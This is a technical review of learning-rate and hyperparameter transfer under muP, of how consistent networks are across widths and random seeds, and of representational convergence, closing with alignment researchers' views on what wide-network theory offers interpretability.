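The standard argument for transfer is that, under µP, the curve of loss against learning rate approaches a limiting curve as the network widens, so the best learning rate must converge too. This argument does not establish how quickly the best rate converges. If it settles only at a width of 100,000, tuning a network of width 256 does not help in choosing the rate for a much wider one.

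Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, call this bare convergence weak transfer. To define something stronger, they compare a network of width n with an infinitely wide one:

- the loss gap a_n is the difference between their losses when each has its own best hyperparameters;
- the hyperparameter gap b_n is the distance between those best hyperparameters;
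- the transfer cost c_n is the extra loss of the infinitely wide network when it uses the best hyperparameters of the narrow one.

The limiting curve is roughly a parabola near its lowest point, so c_n is proportional to b_n². Transfer is fast if c_n shrinks faster than a_n, which means b_n must shrink faster than √a_n. For example, if making the network 16 times wider cuts the loss gap to a quarter, the error in the learning rate has to fall to less than half its previous value.

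Ghosh and colleagues prove that fast transfer is exactly the condition under which transfer saves computation. They compare a grid search on models of a single width with a grid search on small models followed by one large training run. Suppose that a_n falls as 1/√n, b_n falls as 1/n, and a training run costs n². Ignoring constants, a budget a thousand times larger then reduces the remaining loss gap by these factors:

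| | Direct search | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| One hyperparameter | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Five hyperparameters | 2.9 | 5.6 |

If b_n falls only as n^(-1/4), the advantage disappears.

### A proof for linear networks

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) proved weak transfer for deep linear networks. Gradient descent on the squared error trains L matrices of size n × n, while the input and output weights stay at their initial values.

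After one step, the network's output is a polynomial in the learning rate η. The term in η^k comes from changing k matrices at once, and under µP its coefficient is at most of order n^(-(k−1)/2), where n is the width. At infinite width only the term in η remains, so the loss is a parabola in η with a single minimum. For a single training example (x, y) with the squared length of x equal to the input dimension, each of the L matrices adds ηy to the output, so the best learning rate is 1/L. At width n, the best rate differs from its limit by order 1/√n.

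In the standard parametrization (SP), a training step changes the output about n times as much as under µP because the initial output weights are larger. Hayou proves that the best learning rate therefore goes to zero as the width n grows, and in his experiments it fell roughly as 1/n.

Later steps are harder to analyze because, with three trainable matrices, the output after two steps is already a polynomial of degree 24. Hayou uses the master theorem of Tensor Programs to show that the coefficients converge. The best learning rate then converges to a positive number if the limiting loss has only one lowest point. The theorem gives no convergence speed beyond the first step, so it does not establish fast transfer. In experiments, the best learning rate also stabilized in ReLU networks trained with Adam, which the proof does not cover.

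The proof provides little evidence about learned features, because its formula for the first step depends only on the training targets and the similarities between the raw inputs. The formula gives the same rate as one step of regression with a fixed kernel.

Hayou also states that the best learning rate grows without bound in the NTK parametrization, but he does not write out a proof, and the one-step calculation is evidence against it. That parametrization multiplies each matrix by 1/√n, which divides the matrix's effective learning rate by n and cancels the factor of n from the larger output weights. The best rate should therefore converge as width grows, at least for the first step, even in a network whose features barely change.

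### Curvature that agrees across widths

Another explanation is based on the sharpness of the loss surface, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. On a parabola with sharpness 20, gradient descent diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2/20 = 0.1. If networks of different widths have the same sharpness, training should become unstable at about the same learning rate.

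Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, observed that under µP the sharpness reached a threshold that hardly depended on width and stayed there for the rest of training. In SP and the NTK parametrization, networks of different widths developed different sharpness during training, and the learning rate did not transfer.

They attribute the early rise in sharpness mainly to the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel. In the NTK limit this eigenvalue stays at its initial value during training, whereas under µP it changes during training at every width. This links transfer to feature learning more closely than Hayou's one-step formula does.

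As Ghosh and colleagues object, nobody has yet established how the sharpness determines the best learning rate, as opposed to the largest stable one. Gradient descent also often drives the sharpness towards 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so two networks trained at the same rate can end with similar sharpness without having learned similar things.

### A stable part of training and a remainder

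Ghosh and colleagues propose that only a small part of the training process determines the best learning rate, and that this part converges much faster than the loss. To isolate this part, they split the effect of each weight matrix update on the loss into contributions from separate directions, ordered by size. They use a running average of the weights, because the raw weights oscillate too much for a first-order calculation to be accurate.

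One hypothesis is that the top few directions produce most of the improvement, behave almost identically at every width, and determine the best learning rate. The remaining directions account for the advantage of wider networks, but their contribution depends little on the learning rate.

The main test used four-layer language models with widths of 128 to 2,048, trained with Adam on text from Wikipedia. The top 60 directions in each matrix accounted for most of the fall in the loss, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. The contribution of the remaining directions improved with width, especially late in training. The best learning rate at width 128 was practically optimal at every larger width, although the loss gap shrank only as n^(-0.52).

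The results were different for Muon, an optimizer designed to spread each update over many directions. Networks of different widths agreed only on about the top ten directions, and the learning rate tuned at width 128 was clearly too far off for the widest models. This fits the hypothesis, but a follow-up with a related optimizer, Dion, fits it less well. Limiting the number of directions that Dion equalizes greatly improved transfer, yet the split still looked much like Muon's. Ghosh and colleagues suspect such optimizers need a different measure of agreement. They describe their evidence as qualitative, and had to use the network of width 2,048 as a stand-in for an infinitely wide one.

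The split also applies to individual examples. In two-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, some images depended almost entirely on the top directions, and these were visually simple. For the quarter of test images that depended most on the top directions, the best learning rate was the same at every width. For the 5% that depended least on them, the best rate fell as width increased, and the transferred rate gave noticeably worse results. A learning rate can therefore transfer well for the average loss but poorly for rare, difficult inputs.

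### Features without fast transfer, and fast transfer without features

µP does not guarantee fast transfer. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' artificial tasks, a two-layer ReLU network had to decide whether a 64-dimensional point lay inside or outside a sphere. The best learning rate was still drifting at widths of up to 16,384. The fitted trend had b_n shrinking only about as fast as √a_n, so transfer was no better than direct tuning. They suspect that the task is to blame, because a two-layer network needs an enormous number of neurons to represent a sphere accurately.

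On a multi-index target, the best learning rate stayed the same at smaller widths, then jumped at a width of 8,192. Someone who had checked only the narrower networks would have concluded that transfer worked.

The one case where they prove that transfer is fast is a network that learns no features, because its hidden weights are random and fixed and training fits only the output weights. The hyperparameter is the strength of the penalty on large output weights. Both the loss gap and the hyperparameter gap shrink at least as fast as 1/n, so the extra loss from transferring the hyperparameter is of order 1/n² or less. Although this hyperparameter is not a learning rate, the example shows that hyperparameters can transfer quickly between networks that never change their representations.

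### How much of µP is necessary?

In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) tested which parts of µP produce its advantage. They trained GPT-style transformers of widths 128 to 2,048 with AdamW for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each.

Their version of SP already divides every learning rate by n, so it is a stronger baseline than the SP in Hayou's proof. It differs from µP in four settings, and they trained all 16 combinations. They judged each combination by three measures: how well a simple formula fits the losses, whether an error in the learning rate raises the loss by less as networks widen, and how low the loss would be at very large width.

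SP was close to µP on two of the measures. The main difference was that its training was unstable near the best learning rate, which made the error of the fitted formula about three times as large. Changing one setting of SP at a time had these effects:

| Setting | SP | µP | Effect of using µP's rule in SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of the embeddings | 1/n | constant | matches µP on all three measures |
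| Learning rate of normalization layers | 1/n | constant | more instability |
| Initial variance of output weights | 1/n | 1/n² | negligible |
| Scaling of attention scores (head dimension d) | 1/√d | 1/d | errors in the learning rate cost more at large width |

The embedding layer looks up a stored vector for each token. Lowering this layer's learning rate in µP brought back the instability of SP. When Kalra and Barkeshli lowered it partway through a µP run, the final loss was still 0.1 to 0.2 higher, and the increase was larger the earlier they made the change. Convolutional networks trained on small photographs gave a similar result for their first layer.

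Most of the µP recipe therefore seems unnecessary for transfer with AdamW, but the remaining part keeps the first layer learning. Looking up a vector involves no sum over n neurons, so the embeddings need a learning rate that stays constant across widths to change by an order-one amount. If the rate scales as 1/n, their change vanishes as the network widens. Between widths of 128 and 2,048, SP reduces the embedding learning rate by a factor of 16, while µP keeps it constant.

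The corrected SP network also has the same pattern of learning rates as the best Adam combination that Everett and colleagues found, but its infinite-width limit may differ from µP's. If its logits grow with width, as Haas and colleagues found in SP, then hyperparameters can transfer equally well in two networks with different infinite-width limits.

These results warrant caution because each configuration used only one seed, the largest models had about a billion parameters, and all the language models trained on the same dataset. The head dimension was always 64, so the two attention rules differed only by a constant factor of eight at every width.

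Zhou and colleagues got a negligible gain from separate learning rates, but this is only weak evidence that the embedding rate is unimportant. Their models covered a much narrower range of widths, over which a wrong scaling rule has less effect.

### Weight decay after the early phase

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Weight Decay May Matter More than µP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice* that µP's scaling matters mainly early in training and that weight decay is responsible for much of the learning rate transfer afterwards.

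Simple arithmetic suggests how this could happen. AdamW moves each weight by about η per step and also shrinks it by a fraction ηλ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. If successive updates are roughly independent, growth and shrinkage balance when the typical weight size is √(η/(2λ)). Each step then changes the weights by a fraction √(2ηλ) of their size, whatever their initial size was.

Take the hidden weights of two µP networks whose learning rates follow the usual 1/n rule, and scale λ so that ηλ is the same in both:

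| | Width 256 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | 0.001 | 0.0000625 |
| Weight decay λ | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Relative change per step at the start | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Relative change per step at balance | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The balance takes on the order of 5,000 steps to develop. After that, the relative size of the updates no longer depends on width, and the difference that µP built in at the start has disappeared.

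µP gives wide networks smaller relative updates on the assumption that updates line up fully with the activations. Kalra and Barkeshli point out that in practice this alignment is low early in training and never becomes complete. If updates are not much better aligned than the weights themselves, equal relative changes are the more suitable rule.

This could also explain why transfer failed in Lingle's experiments with weight decay as commonly implemented. That implementation keeps λ fixed, so ηλ falls as the network widens, and the balance shifts.

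Weight decay does not fully explain hyperparameter transfer, however. Some of Kalra and Barkeshli's parametrizations transferred reliably without it, and adding it did not fix the most unstable ones. With a fixed number of training steps, stronger weight decay raised the estimated loss at very large width from about 0.01 above that of the best parametrization to about 1 above it.

When they trained larger models for longer, at 20 tokens per parameter, it no longer worsened the loss at large width, but it made transfer more sensitive to errors in the learning rate. The number of steps in that setting grows roughly as n², whereas the theory behind µP holds it fixed. Kalra and Barkeshli leave open how weight decay should scale in that setting.

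### A predicted breakdown: dense associative memories

A theory of transfer should also predict when transfer fails. Holtzman, Krotov and Hanin (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer for Dense Associative Memories*, provide such a case. A dense associative memory is a network that stores patterns and restores a corrupted input by moving it step by step towards lower values of an energy function. They studied a single step of this process, trained to remove noise:

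f(x) = s_2 Wᵀ σ(s_1 W g(x) + b) + c,

where g and σ are nonlinear functions, b and c are trainable offsets, and s_1 and s_2 are multipliers. The same matrix W appears twice, so ordinary µP rules do not apply directly. Holtzman and colleagues also increased the input dimension, the number K of hidden neurons, the dataset and the batch size B together, in fixed proportions.

They first derived scaling rules for a linear σ, and these transferred well. They predicted a problem with ReLU because its activations are never negative, so the hidden vectors of all examples share a large common component. The effect of an update depends on the matrix of similarities between the examples in a batch. The common component gives this matrix one eigenvalue of order KB, while the others are of order K. Doubling all sizes, including K and B, therefore multiplies the large eigenvalue by about four and the others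 by about two.

No single learning-rate rule can suit both the common component and the other directions. A rule that keeps the other directions learning at a steady pace makes the common component unstable in large models, and lowering the rate enough to prevent this makes the other directions learn too slowly. With a fixed batch size, as in the usual theory of µP, all the eigenvalues would grow in proportion to K, so this conflict would not arise.

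The experiments agreed with the prediction. Without a correction, larger models became unstable at lower base learning rates. When Holtzman and colleagues subtracted the layer's average both before and after applying ReLU, the best learning rate transferred again and the loss curves of models of different sizes nearly coincided.

A version that uses softmax, which turns the hidden values into shares that add up to one, has an additional problem with SGD, because neurons with larger shares receive larger updates, which can increase their shares further. The best learning rate was lower for the largest model tested than for the smaller ones. Adam makes the updates more equal in size, and with Adam the best learning rate transferred across model sizes.

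Holtzman and colleagues predicted these failures and found the correction by estimating only how large the activations and the first updates would be. They did not need to know what the network would learn, and they left a full description of its training at infinite size to future work.

### From a shared learning rate to shared features

If trained networks closely follow a feature-learning limit, wide networks should agree on everything the limit determines. If training merely keeps the size of the updates stable, much less agreement should follow:

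| Observation across widths | Networks follow the same feature-learning limit | Only update sizes are stable |
|---|---|---|
| Same best learning rate | expected | expected |
| Similar sharpness | expected | plausible |
| Same loss at a given learning rate | expected | not implied |
| Same kernel in each layer | expected | not implied |
| Same answers to rare or difficult inputs | expected | not implied |

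Both accounts predict transfer, so observing it is only weak evidence for one over the other. Networks with very different representations can also have the same best learning rate, since it is a single number and is usually measured on a coarse grid.

In the trend fitted to Ghosh and colleagues' language models, the loss gap shrinks by a factor of about four between widths of 128 and 2,048, while the best learning rate hardly changes. If their explanation is right, the learning rate transfers at such small widths because it depends mostly on the part of training that converges first as width grows. Its transfer is then weak evidence about the slower-converging part, which distinguishes large models from small ones.

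Even agreement on the fast part would not show that the networks have learned the same features. Ghosh and colleagues compare how much the top directions reduce the loss at each width, but they don't compare which properties of the input those directions correspond to. Two networks could reduce the loss by the same amount using different cues, such as the handwriting in one and a few informative pixels in the other.

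Measurements of update sizes have a similar weakness. Zhou and colleagues found that AdamW's updates had nearly the same magnitude in all layers of their models for long stretches of training, and took this as evidence that the layers learn features equally well. But Adam rescales every gradient to a standard size, so the updates would be about the same size whether or not they produced useful features.

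Transfer offers some support for the minimal kind of feature learning. SP with slow embeddings, whose first layer would stop learning in the infinite-width limit, was less stable and less predictable than µP. In Noci and colleagues' experiments, hyperparameters failed to transfer under the NTK parametrization, whose hidden layers would all stop learning in the limit. Everett and colleagues obtained transfer with it, but only by using a separate learning rate for each layer, which restores feature learning under their assumptions. This pattern suggests that transfer over a full training run works best when every layer keeps changing at a similar pace at all widths. It doesn't show what the layers learn, which researchers can find out only by directly comparing the representations and outputs of trained networks.

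## Experiments on trained networks across widths and random seeds

If wide networks follow a feature-learning limit, they should produce similar outputs for each input and represent it similarly, whatever their width or random initial weights. Researchers have tested this by training many copies of a network and comparing them.

### The Discretization Hypothesis

The idea behind these comparisons is the Discretization Hypothesis, that real networks are noisy, finite approximations of infinite ones. Simon and colleagues apply it to depth as well as width, treating a deep network as an approximation of a continuous process that gradually transforms the input. A finite learning rate, batch size or dataset may also be an approximation. On this view, larger models do better because their approximation error is smaller, and a small model's only advantage is that it saves data, time, memory and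 computation.

Refuting the hypothesis would require showing that finite size has a general benefit that nothing else can provide. A single task on which narrow networks perform better is not enough, especially if stopping the training of a wide network earlier gives the same improvement.

### The same network at different widths

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, 2023) trained image and language networks of many widths under µP, mostly on data the networks had not seen before. They used the widest network as a stand-in for an infinitely wide one. The loss curves nearly coincided above a certain width, which depended on the task.

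| Dataset | Network | Length of training | Width needed for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5M (small images) | ResNet | one pass | 128 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | ResNet | four passes, with altered copies of the images | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | transformer | one pass | about 4,000 |

Practical networks reach these widths. GPT-3, for example, has a width of 12,288.

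The agreement extended to individual predictions. Vyas and colleagues tracked the score each network gave the correct answer for a particular test image or missing word. The widest networks gave similar scores. Across the whole test set, the typical difference from the widest network's scores shrank steadily as width increased.

The networks' internal representations were also similar across widths. Before training, the preactivations in the last block of the CIFAR-5M networks had a Gaussian distribution. Training gave them a non-Gaussian distribution that was almost the same at every large width. A lazy network would have kept the Gaussian shape, so these networks had learned features. The layers' kernels, averaged over several initializations, also matched across widths. Vyas and colleagues did not find the same consistency under the NTK parametrization.

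Shrinking differences between successive widths do not prove that a limit exists. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows forever, although each step is smaller than the last. Vyas and colleagues therefore fitted the final losses on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 with the formula

loss = C n^(-β) + D,

where D is the loss at infinite width. The formula fitted very well, with β clearly above zero, which supports the existence of a limit.

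The transformers' attention patterns also became nearly identical as width increased. Vyas and colleagues widened the models by enlarging each attention head while keeping the number of heads fixed. This is the case where Bordelon and colleagues' theory predicts the same attention for every initialization, so the agreement may not hold for models widened by adding heads.

### Where the agreement breaks down

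On ImageNet and text, the networks matched one another early in training, but the narrower ones later performed worse. Wider networks matched the widest one for longer. The width needed to approximate the limit therefore grows with the length of training.

The standard theory of finite-width corrections does not explain these later differences. It predicts that the gap in loss shrinks as 1/n on every task, but the fitted exponent β depended on the task and was far from 1. The gap in Ghosh and colleagues' language models also shrank much more slowly than 1/n.

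To find out how much of the gap came from random initial weights, Vyas and colleagues averaged the outputs of an ensemble of many networks that differed only in their initialization. An ensemble of narrow networks did better than a single narrow network but worse than a single wide one, so random variation explained only part of the gap. Most of the gap was a systematic effect of narrow width, which they call bias, and this effect was larger on harder tasks.

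They traced part of this bias to the features. For the networks trained on CIFAR-5M, they averaged the final neural tangent kernel over initializations and split it into eigenfunctions. The eigenvalues, which set how quickly regression with the kernel learns each eigenfunction, were nearly the same at every width. But the eigenfunctions of narrower networks suited the task less well, because more of the target function depended on eigenfunctions that the kernel learns slowly.

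Repeated data caused other disagreements. When the networks made many passes over 200,000 images, their training losses did not converge even at the largest widths, although their test losses did. In another experiment, on 50,000 images with half the labels noisy, some ensembles of narrow networks outperformed ensembles of wider ones. Such a result could count against the Discretization Hypothesis, but the advantage of narrow networks is far from general. Vyas and colleagues suspect that it can occur only when training repeats data.

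They also caution that their results are for a fixed training time as width grows. Wikitext-103 has about 100 million words, whereas Lingle trained his largest models on about 190 billion tokens. The close agreement on text therefore comes from training runs that are very short by current standards.

### Do different models learn the same representation?

The limits predict agreement between networks with the same architecture, data and training procedure. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

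The main measure compares each example's nearest neighbours in two networks, meaning the k other examples that each network represents as most similar to it. The score for an example is the fraction of neighbours that the two lists share. If k is 10 and the lists have three examples in common, the score is 0.3. The overall score is the average over all examples.

Huh and colleagues applied this measure to 78 image models with different architectures, datasets and training objectives. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks agreed more with one another than weak models did. They then compared image models with language models by giving the image models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched the image model's neighbours among the pictures.

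One proposed explanation is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so fewer are available to general-purpose models. Another is that larger models can represent more functions, so they are more likely to include the best one. Neither explanation involves an infinite-width limit. If these explanations are right, the data and tasks determine much of the representation regardless of the details of training.

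Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise from a random starting pattern. Simon and colleagues describe an example in which diffusion models with different architectures produced nearly identical images from the same starting pattern.

### Neighbours and distances

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger models can appear more similar for reasons unrelated to what they have learned.

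Wide layers can score as similar even when they share no information. A popular measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers' tables of similarities between examples, and equals one if the tables match up to an overall scale. If both layers contain only independent Gaussian noise and are very wide, each represents all examples as almost equally dissimilar, so their tables look alike. For two noise layers of width d and N examples, linear CKA is about d/(d + N). With 1,024 examples, this is 0.2 at a width of 256 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096.

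Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 such pairs, so even unrelated models are likely to have one pair that scores well by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the examples, so that the pictures no longer matched their captions, and recalculating the highest score each time. They set the new zero at the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded. If this threshold is 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 becomes (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25.

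They then tested 204 pairs of image and language models. The table gives the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models.

| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | all similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | overall shape | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | identity of close neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

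Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which examples are close to one another, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The corrected correlations for the first two measures are much weaker but not zero.

The effect of width also matters for Vyas and colleagues' study because it used CKA as one of its measures. A CKA score that rises with width is weak evidence on its own. The agreement they found between networks' individual predictions does not have this problem.

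You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and uses them. To separate these differences, they connected all the examples into a single network with the smallest possible total link length for each model, then counted the links that two models shared. This measure is global but ignores exact distances, and it generally rose with model ability after correction, as the nearest-neighbour measure did.

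They then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that depended on how closely the two models agreed on its length. A setting τ controlled the strictness, and agreement between models weakened as the test became stricter. Their formula gives these weights:

| Difference in length | τ = 1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.37 | practically 0 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.0001 | practically 0 |

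Two networks that differ only in their random initial weights would probably fail the test at its stricter settings. By the rough 1/√n rule for finite-width variation, their kernels differ by one or two percent at width 4,096. Two networks can therefore fail the strictest test and still have the same infinite-width limit.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains why the choice of measure matters for theory. In Huh and colleagues' idealized analysis, models converge to a common kernel, so they should agree on all distances between inputs, but the nearest-neighbour measure tests only whether they agree on which inputs are close together. The feature-learning limits also predict a common kernel, at least for copies of one network, so shared neighbours only partly support this prediction.

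Networks may also behave the same way without agreeing exactly on distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* cites a result that prediction tasks with a linear output layer determine a representation only up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can change distances by stretching some directions and shrinking others, while the output layer compensates so that the predictions stay the same.

### Similar test scores, different behaviour

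Language models trained with different seeds usually have similar overall performance. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to Pythia, a family of openly available language models, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes. Performance, representations and the course of training were largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much next-token probabilities differ between seeds. Models with different seeds started with nearly uniform predictions, became more similar, and then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly became similar again, but smaller ones never did. Models agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of", than on rare tokens and content words. The larger models' return to similarity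 fits the prediction that random variation shrinks with size, but an average over all tokens gives most weight to the common ones, on which models agree most easily.

Seeds can matter much more on inputs unlike the training data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on sentences similar to the training data. It ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs in which the subject and object had changed places, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

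According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies all started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the initial weights of a new output layer and in the random batches of examples. Some copies learned to use syntax, while others relied on which words the two sentences shared. The standard test could not distinguish the two groups because both strategies work on ordinary sentences. Later work found that the groups lie in separate valleys of the loss surface.

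Some differences between seeds are not meaningful, because a run can score higher just by happening to suit the particular test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) estimated how much of the variation would remain on an unlimited supply of test questions, using 1,000 training runs each of BERT-base and the larger BERT-large on a small language task.

| | BERT-base | BERT-large |
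|---|---|---|
| Spread of error rates on the test set | 0.80% | 2.24% |
| Estimated spread without test-set noise | 0.21% | 2.08% |

Most of the variation in BERT-base was noise from the limited test set, while most of the variation in BERT-large was real, so a larger model is not always more consistent. This does not contradict µP theory, because BERT predates µP and BERT-large is deeper than BERT-base as well as wider.

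### Capabilities that some seeds learn and others do not

Researchers have reported that some capabilities appear suddenly once a language model is large enough. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that chance explains many of these jumps. They trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some networks handling the longer numbers and others mostly failing. Making the networks wider or deeper gradually increased the proportion that succeeded.

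Suppose 30% of seeds learn a capability at one size and 70% learn it at the next size up. A researcher who trains one network of each size has a 49% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed. The capability would then seem to have appeared at the larger size, although 30% of seeds learn it at the smaller size.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured each network's loss on its worst digit, a continuous measure, so they were not an artefact of counting only perfect answers. Networks with one layer never learned to add numbers longer than those they had trained on, however wide they were, even though they were perfect on the trained lengths.

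At infinite width, all initializations give the same outputs, so they all succeed or all fail. The rising success rate is compatible with a limit in which they succeed. But the usual finite-width corrections describe a single bell curve around an average network, not two separate clusters, and the average of a network that can add and one that cannot may resemble neither.

In a second task, counting, the average accuracy sometimes fell as the networks grew. This happened because larger networks were less likely to succeed, while the average among successful networks did not fall.

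Zhao and colleagues also tested pretrained language models from the Qwen2.5 family. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 10% multiple-choice questions, some of the 0.5-billion-parameter models answered in the required format and the rest scored near zero. With more than 20%, all 80 copies learned the format. The 1.5-billion-parameter models learned it consistently at 10%, but the comparison favours them because they were trained for five passes through the data and the smaller models for only two.

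The 2026 paper *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examines such jumps in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds at each size. Capabilities appeared suddenly and at random during training, when a model learned the attention patterns that the task requires. This is consistent with chance playing a larger role among attention heads, since each layer has few of them.

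Other internal structures vary between seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) traces how the attention heads of a small language model come to respond to different kinds of token. Development was broadly similar across four seeds, but a structure that handles spaces and similar tokens went through a distinctive stage in only two of them. The cause of this difference is unknown.

### Initialization, data order or width?

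The infinite-width limit makes different predictions about the possible causes of these differences. The predictions below assume that the number of training steps stays fixed as width grows.

| Cause | Effect at very large width | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | disappears | vary the initial weights, keep the data order |
| Data order | can remain | vary the data order, keep the initial weights |
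| Systematic effect of narrow width | disappears | average over many initializations at each width |

Vyas and colleagues' ensembles separate the effect of the initial weights from that of narrow width. Early in training on CIFAR-5M, the small batch-to-batch fluctuations in their loss curves also matched across widths. The order of the batches therefore still affected the loss in wider networks, as the theory predicts.

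The studies of behaviour are harder to interpret. McCoy and colleagues' copies differed in both the output layer's initial weights and the batches. A wide enough network should always learn the same strategy if the initial weights determined which one a copy learned, but greater width might not help if the batches did. The PolyPythias seeds also change both the initial weights and the data order. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, the variation came from the random weights in the last layers, so the limit would lead us to expect the larger models to be more consistent, as they were. However, the extra passes through the data could also explain this.

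A clearer test would be to train networks of several widths with every combination of a few initializations and data orders, then compare their answers on unfamiliar inputs. Four widths, five initializations and five data orders would require 100 training runs. This is feasible for small models, but Zhao and colleagues replaced only the last layers of their language models because training many large models from scratch is too expensive.

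## What researchers conclude for alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Alignment researchers want to know what a network has learned before it does something harmful. Some hope that theories of wide networks will help, but others expect little from these theories. No experiment has settled the dispute, much of which took place in posts and comments on the forum LessWrong in 2026.

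### Interpretation and idealized models

Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan, of the research organization Principles of Intelligence, accept that interpretability should eventually explain why a real network makes a particular decision. They argue that theories of idealized networks still matter, even though real networks have limited width and many layers, because every interpretation relies on an idealization. When researchers say they understand a mechanism, they mean that they understand a simplified model and that the real network behaves much like it.

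Sparse autoencoders, for example, are a popular tool that splits a layer's activations into many components, only a few of which are active on any one input. They are an attempt to fit the real network to an idealized model from compressed sensing, a branch of applied mathematics. Vaintrob and Greenspan want a collection of such models, each simple enough to analyse but rich enough to reveal new structure, and they think mean-field theory can supply them. They argue that even if nobody had reverse-engineered the network that learned modular addition, the theory would have produced the same trigonometric idea "for free".

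They also qualify these claims. They expect mean-field theory to work best for shallow networks, or for mechanisms that take up only a few layers of a deep one. They reject the question of whether real models are in the mean-field or the kernel regime, since the distinction applies only at infinite width. One can instead ask which limit a particular mechanism resembles. They think recognizing handwritten digits resembles a kernel method, while modular addition needs mean-field theory.

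The modular-addition result would support this programme more strongly if the theory had come first. Nanda and colleagues had already found the trigonometric solution, so theorists knew what to look for. In a stronger test, theorists would derive a mechanism nobody has seen, and interpretability researchers would then look for it in a trained network.

### Bayesian learning or gradient descent?

The most detailed predictions about individual neurons describe Bayesian learning (sampling from the posterior). Developers, however, train networks with gradient descent, which follows a path from its starting point. If that path strongly affects what the network learns, a theory of the posterior may predict the wrong features. Vaintrob and Greenspan reply that experiments with Bayesian learning often find structures similar to those that gradient methods produce, and that dynamical mean-field theory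 covers gradient descent directly.

The same issue came up in the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, in a discussion of singular learning theory, which relates Bayesian learning to the geometry of the loss surface. One commenter suggested that the theory already explains why networks do well on new inputs. On this account, simple solutions need fewer precisely set weights, so they take up more of the space of possible weights, and gradient descent finds them first. Others objected that the theory covers only Bayesian learning and does not show why the solutions it favours are good ones. A defender agreed that there is a gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, but expected it to shrink as researchers found that the posterior probabilities of different regions govern much of what gradient descent does.

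Researchers could measure how much the results of gradient descent and Langevin sampling differ on a task with two distinct solutions. They would train many networks with each method and count how often each solution appears. If the proportions were similar, the Bayesian theories would be a reasonable guide to ordinary training.

### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues propose a programme called "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of training that predicts averages over many weights and examples. They compare it with other ways of studying networks:

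| Level | What researchers study | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | How training changes weights, representations and error | Learning mechanics |
| Biology | Features and algorithms inside a trained network | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Psychology | Capabilities, personality and goals | Studies of a model's behaviour |

Simon and colleagues expect the theory to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, and they do not claim that equations for training will reveal a model's goals. Nobody can even write down a formula that tells a cat from a dog using the pixels of a photograph. Any help with goals would have to come mainly through interpretability, and they describe two ways to support that field.

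Interpretability researchers often leave their assumptions unstated. They tend to assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, that a mechanism sits in an identifiable part of the network, that any one feature matters for only a small share of inputs, and that complex computations consist of simpler parts. A theory of training could establish when these assumptions hold. This matters for safety because a tool that searches for directions can miss a dangerous feature that does not take that form.

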